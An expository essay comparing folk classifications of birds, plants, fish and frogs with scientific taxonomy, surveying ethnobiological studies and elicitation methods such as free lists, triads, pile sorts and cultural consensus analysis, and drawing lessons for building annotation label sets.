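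Bird categories do not always match species as closely as they did among the Fore. The anthropologist Roy Ellen studied the Nuaulu of Seram, in eastern Indonesia. In the chapter *Birds*, Ellen reports that only half of their lowest-level bird categories definitely applied to a single species. Many of the rest centre on a typical species and extend to its relatives. Kukue, for instance, almost certainly refers mainly to the oriental cuckoo, but the Nuaulu also use it for several other cuckoos. They group small songbirds together the most, and one name, soihihi, appears to cover 13 species of flycatcher. Ellen thought such birds had little social significance for the Nuaulu.

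Wilson and Kemp (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, compared published bird names from three unrelated languages with the scientific hierarchy. They counted a match whenever a generic category coincided with a complete branch of that hierarchy, at any rank from species to order. With a 1974 checklist, 55 of 77 categories matched in Anindilyakwa, from northern Australia (71%), 76 of 86 in Tlingit, from Alaska (88%), and 51 of 68 in Zapotec, from Mexico (75%). One that failed to match was the Anindilyakwa category yukwurrijija, which includes two kites, the little eagle and the black falcon, but not the brown falcon. Biologists put the two falcons in the same genus, so no branch of the scientific hierarchy contains only those four birds.

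Wilson and Kemp also tried to find out why the match is so good. The 1974 checklist, which relied mainly on visible features and behaviour, predicted which birds share a name better than either a tree of evolutionary relationships or the 2023 edition of the same checklist. If people's categories simply followed the gaps that evolution has left, the evolutionary tree should have predicted best. For Anindilyakwa and Zapotec, adding the birds' similarity in body measurements, such as mass and beak length, improved the prediction further. These measurements leave out colour, so they are only a rough stand-in for what people see.

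The agreement is real, but it seems to come partly from how people see animals, and it may weaken as taxonomists rely more on DNA. Wilson and Kemp note that the Iban classification of trees is an exception.

### Why the cassowary is not a bird

Most of this evidence concerns the generic rank. Agreement is weaker higher up, and the most famous case comes from the Kalam of the New Guinea highlands, whose name older publications spell "Karam". They have a category for the cassowary, a huge flightless bird with powerful claws, but they do not class it as a bird. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer devoted an article to the question in 1967, *Why is the cassowary not a bird?*

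Flightlessness alone does not explain the difference in how the cassowary is classified. The Nuaulu briefly define manue, their broadest category of birds, as "things which fly", but Ellen reports that they include the cassowary and regard it as having lost its wings.

Bulmer looked instead at how the Kalam lived with the cassowary. According to A Passarinhologa, a Brazilian blog about birds, in the forest the Kalam called cassowaries their siblings and cousins, and Bulmer concluded that this deep, mystical relationship kept cassowaries out of the bird category. Alice Bulmer's *The cassowary's daughter* quotes the Kalam author Ian Saem Majnep, who wrote that trapping a cassowary requires a great deal of magic. Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 2 or the economics of cultural categories* argues that a Kalam person who decided the cassowary was a bird would have to give up the ideas and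 rituals that depend on its being something else.

The Kalam case shows that two classifications can agree at one rank and differ at another. A Kalam hunter and a zoologist would both label the same photograph "cassowary" but disagree about whether "bird" was also correct. Because the case covers only one people and one animal, it cannot show that kinship and ritual caused the Kalam to class cassowaries apart from birds.

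Plant categories can also differ from the scientific ones. In *An Ethnobotanical Account of the Plant Resources of the Wola Region*, Sillitoe (1995) catalogued more than 500 named plant categories among the Wola, also of the New Guinea highlands. The Wola have no word for "plant". They class climbing palms and climbing pandans as vines, but have no class name for palms and pandans that stand on their own. When Sillitoe kept asking for a word for bamboos, some friends offered *pay*, which means "containers", because people use the hollow stems to hold things. Sillitoe thought they said this largely to satisfy the questioner. They could see that bamboos resemble one another but did not customarily group them under a name.

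Berlin knew about such gaps. Tzeltal has no single word for plants either, but Berlin, Breedlove and Raven argued that its speakers still treat plants and animals as two classes, though neither has a name. Berlin's scheme also allows for generics that belong to no life form, such as maize, which many Indigenous people in Mexico do not consider a kind of grass. Cecil Brown compared life-form words across many languages and found that languages tend to acquire words for bird, fish and snake before words for the remaining large animals ("mammal") and the remaining small ones ("wug", Brown's blend of worm and bug).

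A scheme that allows so many exceptions is hard to refute. In *Ethnoclassification, Ethnoecology and the Imagination*, Dwyer (2005) objects that even when people say a plant belongs to no larger class, it still gets a place in the hierarchy as an "unaffiliated" taxon.

### How firm are the ranks?

Dwyer, a zoologist who had drawn up folk taxonomies before coming to doubt them, has a broader objection. People group the same plants one way for cooking and other ways for healing or ritual. Berlin and colleagues separated these "special purpose" classifications from a "general purpose" one, which was based on form and most resembled the scientific one. Dwyer suspects that the general-purpose classification came out of formal question-and-answer sessions and that the people answering saw it as just another special-purpose one.

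In an earlier, looser scheme, Bulmer numbered the ranks as primary, secondary and so on, and used a separate term, "specieme", for a group of creatures that differ from all others in several ways at once. Berlin used a single term, "generic", for both a fixed level in the hierarchy and the place where natural gaps between groups of organisms should appear.

Hunn (1976), in *Toward a Perceptual Model of Folk Biological Classification*, agrees that the vast majority of folk taxa correspond to scientific ones, but points out that deciding which taxa are generic takes an "artful weighting" of linguistic, formal and biological considerations. If an analyst uses biology to help decide which names are generic, some of the agreement counted between generics and biology results from the method.

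Mushrooms are a good test of Berlin's principles because many peoples have little interest in fungi. In *Ethnomycology among the Nuaulu of the Moluccas*, Ellen (2008) applied the principles to Nuaulu mushroom names and found that the principles held in some respects. However, the names covered only a small proportion of the local fungi. The Nuaulu did not label intermediate ranks consistently or clearly separate the generic and specific levels, and usefulness influenced their categories more than it should in a general-purpose classification.

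The Tzeltal, who use some mushrooms as food and medicine, fit the theory better. Lampman (2004) found that they had 51 folk genera of mushrooms, grouped by similarities of form as Berlin predicted, and that only four had subdivisions. But because some mushrooms are poisonous and many look alike, the Tzeltal also had two categories based on use, which cut across the others. The two studies suggest that how tidy a classification is depends partly on how much people need it, though two peoples are too few to establish that.

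Berlin also proposed rules for how people form names. A generic should have a one-part name, like "oak", and a specific should usually add a qualifier, like "white oak", so an analyst can often tell a taxon's rank from its name. In *The question of universals in ethnobiological nomenclature*, Aung Si checked 22 languages of mainland south-east Asia and found that the vast majority of generic names have two parts rather than one, especially those for plants and fish. Brown compared a sample of 36 languages and found that two-part names made up 35% of plant names among farming peoples but only 3.6% among peoples who did not farm.

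Si's finding counts against the naming rule but has little bearing on the claim about gaps, since a two-part name can pick out a single species as well as a one-part name. The finding also suggests that building a taxonomy automatically by treating every "white X" as a kind of X could cause errors. Even in English, poison oak is not an oak and a silverfish is not a fish.

### The same name in a larger region

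The lowest count for plants comes from north-eastern Brazil, where city markets sell medicinal plants as bark, roots and leaves that often can't be identified by eye. For *The "Hidden Diversity" of Medicinal Plants in Northeastern Brazil*, Cavalcanti and Albuquerque (2013) interviewed 22 herbalists at markets in six state capitals and wrote down the names of the plants they sold. They then searched 55 earlier botanical surveys for the species recorded under each name, and analysed the 165 most common names.

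Those 165 names covered 459 species, an average of 2.78 species per name. Only 41 of the names (25%) corresponded to a single species, while quebra-pedra ("stonebreaker") covered nine. But in Pernambuco alone, one of the region's nine states, Cavalcanti and Albuquerque found 138 of the names, covering 203 species. Of these names, 89 (64%) matched one-to-one.

Names can match species less well over a larger area even when nobody confuses two plants. Suppose people in three states use the same plant name, but in each state it refers to a different local species. The name matches one species within each state but covers three across the region. If every name were like this, the rate of one-to-one matches would be 100% in each state and 0% for the region.

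A larger area includes more habitats, with related species replacing one another from habitat to habitat. It also includes communities with different histories, which may have given the same name to different plants. The Brazilian figures fit the first explanation fairly well. Of the 418 species that shared a name with others, 61% shared it with at least one species of the same genus, and 74% were native to Brazil. Only 37% of the species that did not share a name were native. An introduced plant is likely to be the same species in every market, while a native plant may have a different close relative in each forest. Diamond also allowed for this by referring to sympatric species, since the gap between two species is clearest where they live side by side.

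Some of the drop from 64% to 25% was nearly certain, because adding surveys can attach new species to a name but can never remove one. Choosing the most frequently surveyed names probably exaggerated the drop, since those names had the most chances to pick up extra species. The 25% also does not describe any one person's knowledge. These are market names for medicinal plants, matched to species through other people's surveys, whereas an Indigenous community's full classification would include plants that nobody sells.

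*Wild plant folk nomenclature of the Mongol herdsmen* (Liu, 2013) covers a much smaller area, a single nature reserve in Inner Mongolia. In 13 villages, 56 herders named plants from specimens or while walking in the field with the researchers. Of 146 names, 78 (53%) matched exactly one botanical taxon, usually a species but sometimes a variety. Husu did not, because it covers two species of birch.

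Part of the shortfall comes from synonyms rather than different categories. The herders have two names for field horsetail, sobrog ebes and onis ebes, and Liu counts such synonyms separately from the one-to-one matches. Counting kinds of plant instead of names would have given a higher match rate.

Liu also reports a "corresponding rate" of 82.19% and calls it a high level of consistency. That figure equals the 120 botanical taxa divided by the 146 names. It does not measure how well the names match the taxa, because it would rise if each name covered more species. The same calculation gives 278% for the Brazilian names.

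The count was lowest for frogs. In *Folk taxonomy and indigenous names for frogs in Zululand, South Africa*, Phaka, Netherlands and colleagues (2019) showed 13 isiZulu speakers photographs of the 58 frog species in their area, and the speakers used six names in total. None of the names matched just one species. Idwi corresponds exactly to a genus of aquatic frogs, and uvete to a genus of grass frogs. Ixoxo generally means a frog with warty skin, and iselesele means a smooth-skinned frog or any frog the other names don't cover.

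This was a small study, and its method may have missed some names. The participants were volunteers at a workshop, the researchers put each question to the whole group only once, and a photograph can't convey a frog's call and shows little of its size. Still, a few more names would have left the total of six far below 58.

The researchers then made up an isiZulu name for each of the 58 species with the help of one participant, the field guide Bongani Mkhize, often by extending the names that the group had given. A rain frog that zoologists had named *Breviceps bagginsi*, after the hobbit Bilbo Baggins, became isinana sikaBilbo. Such a list should help isiZulu speakers take part in conservation, but it still uses the zoologists' categories, just as any translated label set keeps the categories of the original.

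### When a species list will do

The counts are less comparable than their percentages make them look. They use different units, and each gives one figure for a whole group of people, even though speakers of the same language often disagree about names.

| People and organisms | What the researchers counted | Matches with exactly one species |
|---|---|---|
| Fore, birds | 110 basic names | 85% |
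| Pernambuco, medicinal plants | 138 market names | 64% |
| Tzeltal, plants | generic names | 61% |
| Mongol herders, wild plants | 146 names, including synonyms | 53% |
| Nuaulu, birds | lowest-level categories | about 50% |
| Tzeltal, animals | generic names | 44% |
| North-east Brazil, medicinal plants | 165 market names | 25% |
| Zululand, frogs | 6 names | 0% |

The match is best at the generic rank, for large and distinctive animals that live in the same area. Ludwig and Weiskopf consider it well confirmed for many mammals, such as the jaguar. The jaguar differs from the other cats of the Americas in so many ways that a hunter and a taxonomist will both set it apart, even if they are interested in different things about it. A species list is therefore a sensible place to start for a project that labels photographs of large mammals in one forest, and local people would probably find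 few kinds missing from it.

For small organisms, a species list is usually too fine. Hunn proposed measuring the mismatch by dividing the number of basic folk categories by the number of scientific species in the area. For the Zululand frogs, this gives 6 divided by 58, or about 0.10. Annotators choosing among 58 species would mostly be guessing. A developer could offer genera or families instead, which would suit idwi and uvete, but leftover categories such as iselesele fit no scientific rank. The Tzeltal word pehpen, for butterflies and moths, raises the same difficulty. Hunn found that speakers consistently recognised six kinds of pehpen. All the others were "just butterfly", a group that matches no branch of the scientific hierarchy.

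A list of scientific species is too coarse for crops. An Aguaruna farmer labelling photographs of manioc would have one species name for more than 60 varieties. The labels would lose distinctions among plants that people know especially well, but this would barely change an average rate of matching, because manioc is only one species among the hundreds on a list.

Developers often use the scientific hierarchy as a fallback, so a model that cannot identify the species gives the family or just "bird". A Kalam user could accept the species name for a cassowary but reject the broader label. A project can use scientific species without the ranks above them, and probably should if its aim is to record how people like the Kalam or the Wola classify living things.

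Datasets also need to record where each local name is used. If a developer took the name quebra-pedra from a regional dataset and assigned it to the most common of the nine species it can refer to, the label would be wrong in some markets. Cavalcanti and Albuquerque warn that buyers already face risks when one medicinal species is sold in place of another under the same name, because most of Brazil's medicinal plants have not been adequately studied.

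The Fore had the highest of these match rates, 85% of 110 bird names, but that still left 16 or 17 names that did not correspond to exactly one species. A developer couldn't tell from the percentage which names these were, and would have to check each name with people who use it.

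## Does a community have one set of categories, and how would anyone find out?

A developer who wants to check names with the people who use them has to decide which people to ask. The match rates for the Fore, the Tzeltal and others are calculated as if each people had a single list of names. Researchers usually build such a list by pooling answers from many speakers, and no single speaker may recognise all of it. The anthropologist Norbert Ross and colleagues called the result "an artificial collage of knowledge bits". Renck, Apgaua and colleagues (2022) set out to take this criticism seriously in *Cultural consensus and intracultural diversity in ethnotaxonomy*.

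Anthropologists have several simple elicitation methods for measuring how much of a classification people share. A team designing labels could use them almost unchanged, but the methods measure different things, so members of a community can seem to agree by one method and disagree by another.

### Listing what comes to mind

Free listing starts with an open question. In 2018 Renck and colleagues asked 91 adults in Siribinha, a fishing village of about 500 people in north-eastern Brazil, "What fish do you know?" They wrote down the names in the order people gave them. If someone gave a broad name, such as bagre (catfish), the researchers later asked whether there was more than one type.

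They then calculated a salience index, which gives a name more credit the earlier it comes in a list:

S = Σ[(L − R + 1) / L] / N

L is the number of names on one person's list, R is the position of the fish on that list, and N is the number of people. Anyone who leaves the fish out adds zero. In this invented example, three people list four, two and four fish.

| Fish | First person | Second person | Third person | Salience |
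|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainha | 1st: 1.00 | 2nd: 0.50 | 1st: 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Carapeba | 2nd: 0.75 | 1st: 1.00 | 3rd: 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Cavala | – | – | 2nd: 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Corvina | 3rd: 0.50 | – | – | 0.17 |
| Xaréu | 4th: 0.25 | – | 4th: 0.25 | 0.17 |

Two people listed xaréu and only one listed cavala, but cavala scores higher because it came to mind sooner.

The 91 real lists contained 197 folk taxa. Tainha, a mullet, appeared on 85 lists and had the highest score, 0.717. Renck and colleagues compared the scores with those from simulated lists and judged 33 of the taxa to be salient. Seventy-three names came from one person each. A name this rare may come from the one person who knows that fish well, though researchers often treat such names as unimportant or even as mistakes.

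A fisheries specialist used the names to match 28 of the 33 salient taxa to a scientific species or genus. The matches were not all one-to-one, since the specialist assigned both robalo branco and robalo espalmado to the same species of snook.

The researchers also had to clean the lists, which meant deciding some categories themselves. People in Siribinha call a small *Mugil curema* saúna and a big one tainha. The villagers recognised these as the same fish at different ages, so Renck and colleagues merged them under the more common name to avoid counting the same kind twice. That made sense for the study's count, but a developer who used the cleaned list as labels would have none for saúna. When someone listed a broad name and later gave narrower ones, the researchers kept only the narrower ones. They acknowledge that this probably lowered the scores of some broad categories and raised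 those of narrow ones.

Lists also depend on who makes them. In Siribinha, men named more fish than women on average. *Ethnography and Experiments*, by Ross and Medin, reports interviews with 130 people in Zinacantán, a Tzotzil Maya community in southern Mexico, where women named more trees than men, an average of 9.7 against 8.5. The trees that women listed more often than men were mostly ones women used for firewood. Ross and Medin think men's knowledge of trees has become less accessible as men have left farming for other work. Their evidence is that older men tended to list slightly more trees than younger men, while women's lists showed no such trend.

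### Judging what goes together

A list of names doesn't show how the kinds are related. One way to find out is the triad task, in which a researcher shows a person three items and asks which is the most different. The other two then count as more similar to each other.

Renck and colleagues used this task with 45 of the people who had given lists: 15 fishermen, 15 women who fished or gathered shellfish, and 15 people with other occupations. They chose ten fish at random from the 33 salient ones and photographed them to scale. Each pair of fish had to appear in two triads. Ten fish make 45 pairs, which gives 90 appearances, and each triad contains three pairs, so the task needed 30 triads. At the same rate, 25 fish would need 200. Pilot interviews that used more than ten fish lasted about 50 minutes and tired people out.

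Pile sorting can handle more items. Medin, Ross and colleagues used it in Wisconsin for *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, with 16 fish experts from the Menominee, a Native American people, and 16 from the mostly European American "majority culture" nearby. None were professionals, but they had fished for about 40 years on average, for largely the same fish and with the same methods. Each expert got cards naming 44 local fish, set aside any unfamiliar ones, and was asked to "put the fish that go together by nature" into groups. They then combined the groups into larger ones, and split the original groups into smaller ones, for as long as this made sense to them, and explained each grouping.

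The researchers turned each expert's piles into distances. Two fish in the same smallest group were at distance 1, two that first came together at the next level were at distance 2, and so on. This produced a 44-by-44 table for each expert, which the researchers could compare with everyone else's.

The team chose the wording of the instruction deliberately, because in earlier work people told to sort by similarity typically asked "similar in what respects?" and sorted inconsistently. The procedure was still based on the assumption that fish belong in a hierarchy, and four of the Menominee experts declined to make any larger or smaller groups. Most of these four had sorted by habitat, which cuts across the usual kinds of fish, so a hierarchy would not have made much sense.

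### Recovering an answer key from agreement

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, offered a way to work out what a group knows from how its members agree. Their cultural consensus model starts with an anthropologist who doesn't know the right answers or which people know them. Two people who both know an answer will give the same one, while people who are guessing will match only by luck.

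Suppose the questions are true or false, and that person i knows a proportion D_i of the answers and guesses the rest by tossing a coin. Two people, i and j, then give the same answer with probability

M_ij = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / 2

The first term covers the questions that both of them know. On the others, at least one is guessing, so they match half the time. Suppose Ana and Bento give the same answer to 86% of the questions, Ana and Carla to 72.5%, and Bento and Carla to 70%. Rearranging the formula gives D_i D_j = 2M_ij − 1, so the three products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. The only positive values that fit are 0.9 for Ana, 0.8 for Bento and 0.5 for Carla. The anthropologist can then estimate the right answers by giving Ana's the most weight and Carla's the least.

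The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares finding a community's shared categories to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who did well. As few as four people can be enough for familiar subjects, according to *Culture as Consensus*.

The calculation assumes that there is one answer key. If Ana and Bento had learned one classification and Carla another, Carla would look ignorant. Scoring annotators by how often they match the majority makes the same assumption, and it can be particularly unfair to experts. Renck and colleagues note that when people learn several ways to organise a subject as they gain expertise, experts stray from the consensus more than novices do.

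Researchers check whether a single pattern fits the answers. They make a table of how strongly each pair of people agree, then use factor analysis to give each person one score, chosen so that the product of any two people's scores is as close as possible to their actual agreement. The first eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement this pattern accounts for, and the second measures the same for the best remaining pattern. A high ratio of first to second means that one shared pattern dominates, while a ratio near 1 means that another is about as strong.

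The next table shows the ratio for ten imaginary people. The answers of any two people correlate at 0.6 if they share a classification and at zero if they don't.

| Ten people | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten share one classification | 6.4 | 0.4 | 16 |
| Eight share one, two share another | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.25 |
| Five share one, five share another | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1 |

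As a rule of thumb, researchers often accept a single shared model if the ratio is at least 3. The second group would pass, even though two of its members share a classification unrelated to the majority's. Those two would score zero on the first pattern, so researchers also check that all the scores are positive and fairly high, and that the first pattern accounts for much of the variation. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (2016) proposes testing more directly, by checking whether the recovered answer key predicts people's responses better than guessing.

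The ratio also depends on what counts as agreement. Ross and Medin obtained a ratio of 6.0 for the lists of trees from Zinacantán, which looks like strong consensus. But they counted two people as agreeing about a tree if neither had listed it. The lists included 71 kinds of tree in all, and most people named about nine. Two people who each named nine, with none in common, would still have agreed on 53 of the 71, or 75%. Ross and Medin report that agreement drops dramatically if only shared mentions count. They argue that a tree neither person mentions is one that neither finds salient. That is a reasonable defense in a study of salience, but shared omissions would be poor evidence that two annotators use the same labels.

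### Ten fish in Siribinha

The triads from Siribinha failed all of these checks. The ratio was about 1.6, the first pattern accounted for only 20% of the variation, and some people had negative scores. Renck and colleagues concluded that the village had no consensus on how to classify fish.

The reasons people gave help explain this. Most went by the fish's appearance, but others by taste, price, where a fish lives or how hard it is to catch. Xaréu and bagre fidalgo stood out from the other eight for several reasons. One villager found them less tasty, and another pointed out that both are carregado, a term for fish that some people should avoid, such as anyone with a wound or women who have just given birth.

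Some of the disagreement was systematic, since both gender and occupation were related to how people classified the fish. But the test statistics imply that the two together accounted for only about 14% of the variation between people. Dividing the village into fishers and non-fishers, or men and women, would not have produced groups that each had a single classification.

The choice of fish probably made consensus harder to find. Among the ten fish, only two pairs share a genus, and each pair appeared in two triads, so only four of the 30 triads included such a pair. People who know catfish, mackerel and snook well may still have no settled answer when asked to choose between the three. Renck and colleagues accept that a larger set, with several catfish and snooks, would probably have produced some clusters, but they doubt it would have produced a consensus.

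Their result therefore concerns how people group the fish and leaves open whether they would agree on the name of a fish in the net. Ellen (2023), in *Identifying Plants as a Process of Cultural Cognition*, distinguishes these two skills as classification and identification. A project could manage without an agreed classification if it only needs the right name on each photograph, but not if it needs a taxonomy.

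### The same experts, asked differently

The Wisconsin experts agreed far more. Across both groups, the pile sorts gave a ratio of 7.6, the first pattern accounted for 57% of the variation, and all 32 scores were positive. A developer who saw only those figures might reasonably have adopted one taxonomy for everyone.

Medin and colleagues then checked for agreement beyond the shared pattern. For each pair of experts, they multiplied the two scores to predict agreement, then subtracted the prediction from the actual agreement. Menominee experts agreed with one another more than predicted, while majority-culture experts showed no reliable extra agreement among themselves. The two sets of experts differed much more in the reasons they gave for their groupings than in the groupings themselves.

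| Reason for a group | Menominee | Majority culture |
|---|---|---|
| Kind or appearance, such as "bass family" | 33% | 62% |
| Ecology, such as "river fish" | 40% | 6% |
| Use or value, such as "game fish" | 27% | 32% |

The Menominee experts sorted trout near other river fish, while the majority-culture experts sorted them near other desirable fish. Twelve majority-culture experts had a group for undesirable or "garbage" fish. Five Menominee experts also had one, but they generally did not include suckers in it. Comparing each community's sorts with scientific taxonomy would not have revealed these differences, because the correlations were almost equal, at 0.60 for the Menominee and 0.62 for the majority culture.

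In another task, the researchers asked 15 experts from each group how 21 kinds of fish affect one another. They asked about every pair in both directions, a total of 420 questions in about an hour. Menominee experts reported a relation in 62% of cases and majority-culture experts in 46%. Menominee experts also described more relations in which the two fish help each other. Majority-culture experts tended to answer as if all the fish were adults. They would say that northern pike eat walleye, for example, but not that a large walleye may eat a small pike.

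The difference between the groups does not seem to mean that the Menominee knew more about ecology, because it disappeared when the researchers asked 14 experts from each group to sort fish by shared habitat and let them put a fish in more than one pile. The ratio was 9.5, higher than for the first sort, and neither group had a distinct pattern. In later interviews, the researchers asked again about 34 of the pairs, at a slower pace.

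| Relations reported for the 34 pairs, on average | Menominee | Majority culture |
|---|---|---|
| Fast task, 6 to 10 seconds a question | 28.3 | 17.3 |
| Slow task, about 30 seconds a question | 32.6 | 29.3 |

When they had more time, majority-culture experts mentioned many more cases where one fish eats another's eggs or where each fish affects the other. Medin and colleagues concluded that the two groups had much the same knowledge but organised it differently, so that different parts came to mind first.

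The habitat sort is good evidence for this. The slow task is weaker evidence, because the researchers hadn't designed it to test the effect of speed. They asked far fewer questions, as filler in interviews a year or more later, and most of the people had answered them before, so less fatigue or more practice could also explain some of the change. And with only 14 people in each group, a small difference could have remained without being statistically reliable.

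Even so, it would be risky to infer a group's ontology from a single task. Both groups could sort fish by habitat, but only the Menominee tended to do so when the instruction left the choice to them. Developers can learn which categories people use spontaneously by asking an open question, but to learn which ones people are able to use, they have to ask about those categories directly and allow time. Annotators working quickly through a long queue will mostly give the first category that comes to mind.

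### Naming sorghum in the field

Farmers in eastern Ethiopia have grown sorghum for centuries. In *Infra-specific folk taxonomy in sorghum (Sorghum bicolor (L.) Moench) in Ethiopia*, Mekbib (2007) tested whether they gave the same names to the same plants. Mekbib planted 44 of the region's main folk varieties at a research station and asked 30 farmers to name them.

On average, a farmer named about 14 of the 44 correctly, gave about 23 a different name and did not recognise six. The best farmer got 23 right, and nobody else reached half. These figures are approximate because the counts for several farmers don't add up to 44. Some farmers lumped sorghum varieties together and others split them.

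These scores are low partly because the knowledge is spread across many farmers. Farmers had about nine varieties on their own land, and Mekbib estimates that an average farmer can name 10 to 15. The varieties they identified correctly were mostly the ones that dominate locally. Mekbib recorded more than 78 varieties across the region, so the full list describes what the farmers know collectively, and no one in the test came close to knowing all of it.

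Some of the names marked wrong may not have been mistakes either. Mekbib found that Amhara farmers call one dark-grained variety zengada, while Oromo farmers call it fitibile or chiquere. Farmers also use the name afukanni for several different varieties that ripen early. The marking allowed only one correct name for each plot. When Mekbib instead gave panicles (the grain heads) to groups of farmers, they argued until everyone agreed on a name. This procedure gives each panicle one name, but anyone who sees only the names can't tell whether the group agreed easily or after a long argument.

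### Is "the community's ontology" the researcher's invention?

Ellen has long criticised anthropologists for writing as if every member of a community were an "omniscient speaker-hearer" who knows the whole classification. Ellen asked groups of Nuaulu to sort plants they had collected that day. People argued, sometimes loudly, and moved specimens from pile to pile. They usually reached some kind of consensus, but some people gave way reluctantly. Ellen knew of no earlier occasion when the Nuaulu had met to identify plants like this, so the agreed piles were partly a product of the research.

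The Nuaulu also provide some of the best evidence that a community can share categories. When Ellen surveyed 11 forest plots, people agreed on the names of 97.5% of the trees on average, and on every tree in seven of the plots. Pooling answers could not have produced that much agreement. Ellen found much less agreement on names for varieties of a single crop, which fits the sorghum results. The differences between varieties can be gradual, and people have little chance to discuss the rarer ones.

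The objection is stronger against some composites than others. An English dictionary contains more words than any one person knows, but each word has speakers who use it, and nobody thinks the dictionary is a fiction. A pooled list of sorghum names is similar. Pooling the relations between categories is riskier, because averaging one person's sort by habitat with another's sort by eating quality may produce a taxonomy that no one in the community would recognise.

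How much structure people share seems to depend on the subject and the task, and the studies differ too much to show whether some communities share more than others. The Wisconsin researchers chose people whom other fishers had named as experts and asked them to sort 44 fish. The Siribinha researchers included people who did not fish for a living and asked them to compare ten fish, three at a time. Either difference could have lowered the ratio in Siribinha. Renck and colleagues advise against treating a community as either a single mind or a collection of unrelated individuals.

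Many projects never measure the variation at all. In Yunnan, in south-western China, Zhao, Brofeldt and colleagues (2016), in *Can Community Members Identify Tropical Tree Species*, had three men name 1,071 trees. Village representatives had chosen them for their interest in the forest and experience of it. They named 95% of the trees, and the survey cost a third as much as one by botanists. But they discussed the trees and answered as a team, so the data contain one name per tree and no record of what other villagers, including any of the women, would have said. (Whether three people may speak for a village is a separate question from whether they know the trees.)

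### Which method for which label set

A team designing labels would learn something different from each method.

| Method | What the team would learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Free list | Which names to consider, and how many people offer each | Whether two people use a name for the same thing |
| Naming test | Whether people apply the names alike, and who knows which kinds | Kinds that people distinguish but don't name |
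| Triads | Which of about ten kinds people see as alike | The rest of the classification |
| Pile sort with reasons | Whether the labels form a hierarchy, and on what grounds | Groupings that cut across each other, unless a card can go in several piles |
| Consensus analysis | Whether one label set would suit everyone in the sample, and whom it would suit badly | Why people differ |

The consensus check might be the most useful of these for developers, because they could run it on labels they already have. Suppose that the seven Malay speakers and three Iban speakers from the earlier voting example label many kinds of forest tree, and that their labels correlate at 0.6 within each group and at zero between the groups. The two largest eigenvalues would be 4.6 and 2.2, a ratio of 2.1. A ratio that low is a reason not to settle the labels by majority vote. But the calculation uses each annotator's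 separate answers, so the developer would have to run it before merging them.

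## Why do categories diverge, and can one set be translated into another?

A consensus check can show that Malay and Iban speakers label trees differently, but not why, or whether one set of labels can be converted into the other. The usual tool for converting labels is a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one classification onto those of another. For the Bornean trees, a crosswalk works without error only from Iban to Malay, because every lumok and every pingan is a tarap. A program converting tarap into Iban would have to guess between lumok and pingan, and if the two trees were equally common it would be wrong half the time.

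How often this happens depends on why people's categories differ. In *Overlapping Ontologies and Indigenous Knowledge*, Ludwig proposes a model of partial overlap, in which two ontologies share some categories but each also has categories the other lacks. The model has to explain both the shared categories and the differences.

### One animal, two bodies of knowledge

Ludwig starts from the idea that a kind is a cluster of properties. Jaguars tend to share bone structure, fur patterns, hunting behaviour and genes, so someone who knows a few of these can predict others. No single property is essential. Ludwig and El-Hani (2025), in *Transformative Transdisciplinarity*, point out that a jaguar born without a tail is still a jaguar, and that any particular gene may be missing from an individual. They contrast the jaguar category with "animal born on a Tuesday", which is clearly defined but doesn't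 help anyone predict an animal's other properties.

Two groups can recognise the same kind through different properties. Tzeltal speakers call the jaguar balam and zoologists call it *Panthera onca*. A Tzeltal hunter may know the smell of its excrement and the habits of the local population, while a zoologist knows its anatomy and genetics. In Ludwig's diagram, a kind has nine properties. Each group knows six of them, including three that both groups know. Their words still refer to the same animals, and together they know all nine properties.

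A count of bowhead whales in Alaska shows how much pooling can matter. Indigenous whalers fought a hunting ban imposed in 1977 and won a quota instead, which required a population estimate. Scientists counted fewer than 3,000 whales from what they could see. The hunters objected that whales also migrate under the ice when the lead, a crack of open water, is closed. A new census that accounted for this put the population at 6,000 to 8,000. The two sides disagreed about where the whales were, but they meant the same animal by "bowhead."

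A crosswalk is easy to write in such cases, because each side has one name for the kind. A developer could keep the label and attach the hunters' knowledge to it. Critics of projects like this, such as the anthropologist Paul Nadasdy, object that scientists take from a community only what fits the scientists' existing categories.

### Soils, bats and mushrooms

Ludwig gives two reasons why groups may recognise different kinds, one of which is that they have different goals. Yucatec Maya farmers in Mexico classify soils partly by depth, stoniness and drainage, which matter a great deal for their crops. According to Ludwig, scientific systems such as the World Reference Base for Soil Resources, an international standard, often leave out these properties. Two fields with the same international label could therefore have quite different soils to a Maya farmer, and translating one set of names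 into the other would not recover the difference. But if the surveyors had also recorded each field's depth, stoniness and drainage, someone could work out the Maya category from those measurements.

Goals can also affect much broader categories. The Itza' Maya of northern Guatemala class bats with birds, as ch'iich', while biologists who classify by descent class them as mammals. Ludwig and El-Hani argue that bats share a cluster of properties with birds, including wings, light bones, a keeled breastbone and a diet of fruit and insects, and that both spread seeds through the forest. People who live from that forest have good reason to care about what animals do there. Zoology has no single word for ch'iich', but the category is fairly easy to translate because "birds and bats" comes close.

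Ludwig's other reason is that clusters of properties vary from place to place. The Tzeltal of highland Chiapas recognise a kind of mushroom called tsa' wakax. It is usually small, brown and short-lived, with gills and a thin stalk. It grows on grassland between June and October, shrivels in the sun and is inedible. In the highlands these properties go together, so someone who finds a thin-stalked mushroom on grass in October can infer that it is probably not good to eat. As a thought experiment, Ludwig suggests that mushrooms with the same look might grow in other places and seasons in the Appalachian Mountains, where the inference might fail. A Tzeltal forager, who has little reason to care about Appalachia, can still use the category, but it is of little use to a mycologist who wants categories that hold everywhere.

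Either reason alone can make categories diverge. Two communities with the same goals may need different mushroom categories because different mushrooms grow around them, and two communities in the same valley may classify its mushrooms differently because only one uses mushrooms as medicine.

A category can be local and still be easy to translate. Inuit in Nunavut know that Arctic foxes in their region feed in two ways, one marine and one terrestrial, and that the foxes' fur differs accordingly. This knowledge is as local as the Tzeltal knowledge of mushrooms, but it concerns an animal that zoologists already recognise, whereas a biologist translating tsa' wakax would first have to accept a new kind.

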